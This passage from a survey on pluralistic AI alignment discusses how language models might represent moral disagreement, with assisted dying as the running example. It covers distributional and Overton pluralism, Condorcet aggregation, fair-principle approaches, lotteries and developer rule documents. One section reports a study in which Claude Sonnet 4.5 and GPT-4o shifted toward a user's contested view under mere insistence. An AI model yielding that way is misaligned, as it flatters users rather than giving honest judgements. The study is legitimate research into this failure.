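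A good match overall can hide large errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal groups, one that favours an option by 80% to 20% and one that opposes it by the same margin. A model that attributes each group's views to the other still produces the correct overall split of 50–50. They also warn that the probabilities a model assigns to listed options, the answers it writes and the percentages it states when asked are different measurements. The divergences in the table use option probabilities, so they don't show how often a chatbot would argue for each side in its own words. For open-ended questions, there is often no record of how often people give each answer. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes to estimate the range of answers from a sample of human responses and then check which parts of it a model's outputs reach.

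A model that follows distributional pluralism gives inconsistent answers by design. Under the 60/40 split, a user who asks about assisted dying twice has a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of getting opposite answers, and a user who asks three times has a 72% chance of seeing both. A developer could sample one answer per user and keep it fixed, but nearly half of users would then always get the answer they rank last. Sorensen and colleagues add in the 2024 paper that proportional sampling produces a common view often even when it is harmful, and that it is not obvious which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

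### One set of weights or several models

Modular Pluralism, which Feng, Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt at all three forms. A general language model works with several smaller ones, each fine-tuned on text from a different community. For an Overton answer, the system merges the smaller models' comments into a summary. For a steered answer, it relies on the comment that best fits the requested viewpoint. For a distribution, it averages the answers that follow from each comment:

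$$P_M(y\mid x)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,P_k(y\mid x),$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution for community $k$ and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to one.

This arrangement makes it easy to see where a view came from, but its output depends on which communities are listed. With one module per camp and equal weights, A and B each get half the answers. If a developer splits the second camp's module in two, B gets two thirds, although nobody's views have changed. Wu and Bodhwani point out this sensitivity and note that no choice of weights can restore a viewpoint that has no module. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the original tests checked answers for values from an existing dataset or compared two responses to see which was more pluralistic, without asking the people who hold each view whether they felt represented. VITAL, a 2025 dataset, applied the same two kinds of test to questions about health.

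Later work tried to get the Overton result from a single model. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models with a reward for the share of reference viewpoints that an answer matches, plus a smaller reward for avoiding repetition. Without the second reward, answers kept getting longer, because extra text raised the measured coverage without adding distinct views.

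They then scored several systems on an adjusted version of the Overton benchmark, with a language model as the judge, so the scores aren't comparable with the human ratings above.

| System | Overton score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 0.337 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted for several perspectives | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-8B after the new training, with no such prompt | 0.428 |
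| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 0.441 |

Here, separate community models did no better than one well-trained model or a strong model with a suitable prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Modular Pluralism because its community models were versions of the older Mistral-7B, although a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. A language model generated Fu and colleagues' reference viewpoints and people only reviewed them, so their training may have taught the model to match the range of views that another model generates.

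Pooling answers from different models raises coverage. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models' answers covered it, the score was 0.687, compared with 0.417 for the best single model. The pooled answers still missed almost a third of the viewpoints, and a user would have to read all eight to benefit. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using different models and how much from making eight attempts.

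Separate reward functions have a measured advantage only in reward modelling, before a policy is trained. Policies trained on Halpern and colleagues' calibrated ensembles could serve all three forms of pluralism, but the experiments scored only how well the reward functions reproduced raters' splits, not the answers such policies would give people in each camp.

The best case for separate models may be for having one for each task rather than one for each moral camp. Spectrum-tuned models can be steered and can reproduce a distribution of answers with one set of weights, but they generally do worse than instruction-tuned models on standard ability tests and often ignore requests such as a five-word limit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best answer and reproducing a spread of answers may conflict so much that developers will need a different model for each.

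## Which moral disagreements a model should preserve

A developer may know for certain that 40% of raters prefer the firm no on assisted dying and still not know whether a model should give their view any weight. That depends partly on why those raters chose it and partly on a moral question the developer can't answer from rating data.

### What may lie behind a camp

The same camp could form for several different reasons. Its members may hold a false belief about how often doctors act without a patient's consent where assisted dying is legal. They may have read an ambiguous prompt as asking about patients who never requested death. Some may expect to lose income if the law changes, or may simply dislike the people who campaign for it. Others may have thought hard and concluded that a doctor must never intend a death. The win rate is the same in every case. Repeating the question wouldn't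 do much to distinguish these reasons, because people can hold a prejudice or a mistaken belief as firmly as a principle.

Follow-up questions can separate some of these causes. A developer can reword the prompt, or supply the relevant facts and see who changes their mind. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider this a real but partial improvement because people's existing opinions can influence their answers to the hypothetical question. Self-interest and prejudice are harder to detect because few people report them.

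What raters thought they were judging also matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what people want for themselves, what they think best all things considered, and what they judge to be a good example of its kind, such as a helpful answer. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but a developer would learn little from this about whether the model should write them. Likewise, a rater who prefers one answer may agree with it or may only find it better written.

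### When pooling opinions finds the truth

If a moral question has a right answer, at least one camp is wrong, and pooling many judgements is a natural way to reduce error. The Condorcet jury theorem gives the best argument for doing so. Suppose an odd number $n$ of raters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

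$$P=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P$ approaches 1 as the number of raters grows. With $p=0.6$, the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, $P$ approaches 0, and with $p=0.4$ the majority of 101 raters is wrong about 98% of the time.

When raters divide into camps, the assumption that their answers are independent fails. Suppose that on each of a long list of disputed questions, everyone in the larger camp (60% of raters) gives one answer and everyone in the smaller camp gives the opposite. If the larger camp is right on 60% of the questions, the average rater is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. With 10,001 independent raters of that accuracy, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time. But here the majority is always the larger camp, so it is right 60% of the time however many raters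 the developer hires.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, explain why errors in human judgements are hard to correct for moral questions. A face-recognition system trained on clear photographs can identify faces in blurred ones that people can't, and developers can check the results because they know who is in them. Nobody has a comparable answer key for controversial moral cases. If most people in a society wrongly believed that a self-driving car should endanger the old to protect the young, a model trained on their judgements would learn the mistake, and testing it against more of their judgements would not expose the error.

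Pooling is still useful for the parts of a moral dispute that can be checked. For example, what the law permits and how often doctors break it don't depend on what raters believe. A model should correct a group's factual mistakes, even when the group is large, and then determine what disagreement remains.

### Principles that opponents could accept

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that even if someone found the true moral theory, reasonable people would still disagree with it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on everyone else. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. He suggests three ways to find them: identifying principles people already share for different reasons, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position, and putting proposals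 to democratic discussion and a vote.

Human rights are Gabriel's main example of shared principles. People in many traditions endorse them, some because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid things, so they often give little guidance about what to do. And both sides of the assisted-dying debate appeal to rights.

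The second method is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose a rule for the assisted-dying prompt without knowing which camp they will belong to. If they treat themselves as equally likely to be anyone and maximise their expected utility, as Harsanyi proposed, they will choose the policy with the highest average utility. If they guard against ending up in the worst position, they will choose the policy that is best for the worst-off camp. The two policies are the same in version one but differ in version two. The veil stops people from favouring their own camp, but it doesn't settle which objective to use.

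*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* tested the idea with an AI assistant in a group task. Participants who didn't know their own position more often told the assistant to help the worst-off. But the task was about distributing benefits, and people may reason differently about whose moral view a model should express.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that the common aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless is incomplete and ignores the need to justify a model's behaviour to the people it affects. The assisted-dying prompt shows that people can disagree about what counts as "harmless". Supporters of assisted dying think that arguing against a suffering patient's wish to die harms the patient, while opponents think that encouraging the wish does. Gabriel and Keeling want models to follow principles chosen through fair processes, which moves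 the dispute to how those processes are designed.

### What people expect from an assistant

People who will never agree about assisted dying may still agree about how a general-purpose assistant should discuss it. An opponent can believe it is wrong and also think that a chatbot shouldn't press that view on a dying stranger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base their proposal on this kind of agreement. They argue that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from values and reasons, and because they change with context. In their view, everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate norms for its role, and raters' choices should serve only as evidence about those norms.

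They describe a good assistant as one that recognises that some choices are hard and some options are not comparable. It helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. Developers could test how much raters agree by asking each one which answer they agree with and which answer an assistant used by both camps should give. If raters split into camps only on the first question, there is little conflict over what the model should do.

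When the parties don't agree on norms either, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the agreement the parties would hypothetically reach, or letting each group run its own system if that has little effect on anyone else. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the first option by proposing approximations for cases where working out a full agreement would take too many resources. Someone still has to predict the agreement, though, and a developer could easily predict one that resembles the developer's own views. Separate systems don't resolve the assisted-dying case if opponents object to what other people's models tell patients.

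### A camp that would deny other people's rights

The outcome of a negotiation also depends on who takes part. Kazeev and Phan object that if enough of the parties hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They also count well over two billion adults in populations where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. That total seems to include the minorities who disagree, so it overstates how many people hold the view, but the number is clearly very large. A model that expressed opinions in proportion to how many people hold them would express such views in a substantial share of its answers.

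Kazeev and Phan would align models with what people aspire to instead of the attitudes that surveys and ratings record. They propose a fixed minimum standard: the model should aim to solve the user's actual problem while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, it can adapt its language and conventions to the user. Where values legitimately differ, as between individualism and collectivism, it can also adapt its recommendations and present the range of reasonable views.

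This works well against flattery and factual error, but the floor doesn't exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. Their test allows a value if no external benchmark shows one side to be right and both sides are compatible with the floor, and they say views about gender roles have no such benchmark. The view that wives should obey their husbands could therefore pass in a country whose law permits it, because the model could state it accurately, honestly and lawfully. Kazeev and Phan plainly want to exclude caste segregation and domestic violence, but to do so they need a moral principle about how people may treat one another.

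Gabriel argues that developers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices, even widely supported ones. Schuster and Kilov define reasonable moral disagreement as disagreement between views that are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, including individual rights and tolerance. This definition openly favors liberal values, and people who reject those values have no reason to accept it. But a developer's refusal to set any such limit is also a choice, and the people whose rights are in dispute suffer most from it.

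A statistical rule can't determine which moral disagreements a model should preserve. Pruning outlying reward functions, for instance, would keep the preferences of a majority that wants to deny a minority's rights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to those whom a harm affects most, or even all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That protects small groups better than a majority vote, but anyone can claim to object strongly.

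A model that excludes a view can still discuss it. It can explain what defenders of caste segregation believe and why, as a historian would, without recommending segregation or giving that view a share of its advice. Deciding which views to exclude is harder, because opposing sides can both appeal to rights. Supporters of assisted dying say that opponents deny patients the right to decide about their own lives, and opponents say that legalisation endangers disabled people. A more useful test may be whether a view's supporters would deny some people a protection they claim for themselves. Defenders of caste segregation fail that test, but people can support or oppose assisted dying without failing it.

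### Bringing disagreement into the open

For disagreements that pass, a model could reflect both camps across its conversations but show each user only one side, for example by arguing for the firm yes (A) with supporters and for B with opponents. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, regard this as a failure of pluralism that aggregate measures miss. They want a model to say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts with other views, and change its position in response to reasons rather than the user's annoyance.

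One study tested two models on conversations in which a user made a contested claim and then insisted on it without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Independent coders judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's rested on good reasons. The models changed their views most often on interpersonal and professional questions, where there were fewer facts to rely on.

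These numbers need careful interpretation because the user never supplied a new reason, which left little room for a principled change of mind. A third of the prompts also contained broadly correct claims, and the models may have been right to move towards them. The paper's combined score has a more basic problem. It multiplies three ratings of the model's second reply, one of which is zero unless the reply acknowledges that its perspective is partial. Only 11.6% of Claude's second replies did this, which limits its average score to 0.116, but the paper reports 0.21. The finding that the models often yielded to mere insistence doesn't depend on this score.

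Openness about disagreement suits the assisted-dying prompt better than any fixed verdict because it gives users the opposing case without requiring the developer to settle the question. But it can't replace the other approaches. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to mention, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about what counts as a principled reason. And a system that must act, for example by ranking patients for a transplant, can't just present both sides.

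### Deciding by lottery

A lottery gives each camp a fair chance before the draw. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* defends some randomness in algorithmic decisions on the basis of John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a coin toss respects both claims, while a fixed rule might give one patient no chance.

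The argument is stronger when one model answers many people. Schuster and Kilov point out that human decisions vary with who makes them, so a driver may get a ticket from one officer and a warning from another. An AI system that applies one rule everywhere removes this inconsistency but makes any bias in the rule systematic. If a model always answers A and A is wrong, everyone who asks gets the wrong answer, whereas a 60/40 lottery between A and the right answer would give 40% of them the right one.

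But a moral verdict isn't scarce like a kidney, since a model can give both camps' arguments to everyone. It's also not obvious that opponents of assisted dying have a claim to 40% of the advice that other people receive. And two patients in the same situation could get opposite verdicts. The only honest explanation for the difference would be the random draw, which gives neither patient a reason to believe the verdict.

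Lotteries therefore seem more defensible for allocating things that people can't share than for answering moral questions. A model that presents both sides of a moral question could still choose at random which side comes first, so that neither always gets the advantage of going first or last.

### The rules that developers write

Leading developers mostly ask their models to present contested moral questions without settling them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it said that models should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda, and that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. In the outline of the main rules in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's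 Model Spec 2.0*, a model assumes an objective point of view by default, but should also present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and must avoid hateful content directed at protected groups. Under the 2025 version, models should give context and differing perspectives on moral questions without taking a stance, but should clearly call violations of fundamental human rights wrong.

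Anthropic takes a similar approach in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude. It asks Claude to offer balanced information on political questions and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also asks Claude to keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself by default, as many professionals do when dealing with the public.

These instructions most resemble the idea of negotiating norms for an assistant's role, but the companies wrote the norms themselves. The exception for human rights resembles Gabriel's limits on oppressive practices, and the insistence on accuracy resembles Kazeev and Phan's floor. Neither company asks its model to give moral verdicts in proportion to public opinion.

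As Halpern and colleagues note, a constitution is itself the product of aggregating preferences over principles, and its authors decide whose preferences count. Those who apply it then make further choices. For example, an early Anthropic principle, quoted in *Constitutional AI Alignment*, told the model to choose the response that was "as harmless and ethical as possible", which leaves whoever interprets the principle to settle disputes over what is ethical. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that principles conflict or fail to favour either response in a substantial portion of preference data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that raters currently have too much unexamined freedom to resolve such cases.

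In 2023, Anthropic tried to involve more people in writing a chatbot's rules through Collective Constitutional AI. Schuster and Kilov report that about 1,000 Americans proposed or voted on rules, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Most statements had broad support, but the voting software identified two groups that disagreed over whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, actively address historical injustices, and put the common good before individual preferences or rights.

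To choose rules that both groups could accept, the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A rule with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.19, while one with 70% in both scores 0.49. Group size isn't part of the formula, so a large group can't outvote a small one. The method also favours rules the groups already agree on and leaves out those that divide them. If supporters and opponents of assisted dying used it, they might well adopt "present both sides fairly", but they wouldn't adopt a rule that stated either side's verdict.

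Public input at this stage doesn't settle how a model will behave. Schuster and Kilov imagine citizens choosing the principles for a system that advises judges on criminal sentences. After training, it recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences, and the citizens can't tell which of their principles led to this or how. Schuster and Kilov therefore emphasise holding systems to account after training more than involving people in it. They want indirect democratic oversight, and they want each decision to come with reasons that the people affected can contest. Those reasons would have to be the ones that actually produced the decision, which is still difficult to verify for a language model.
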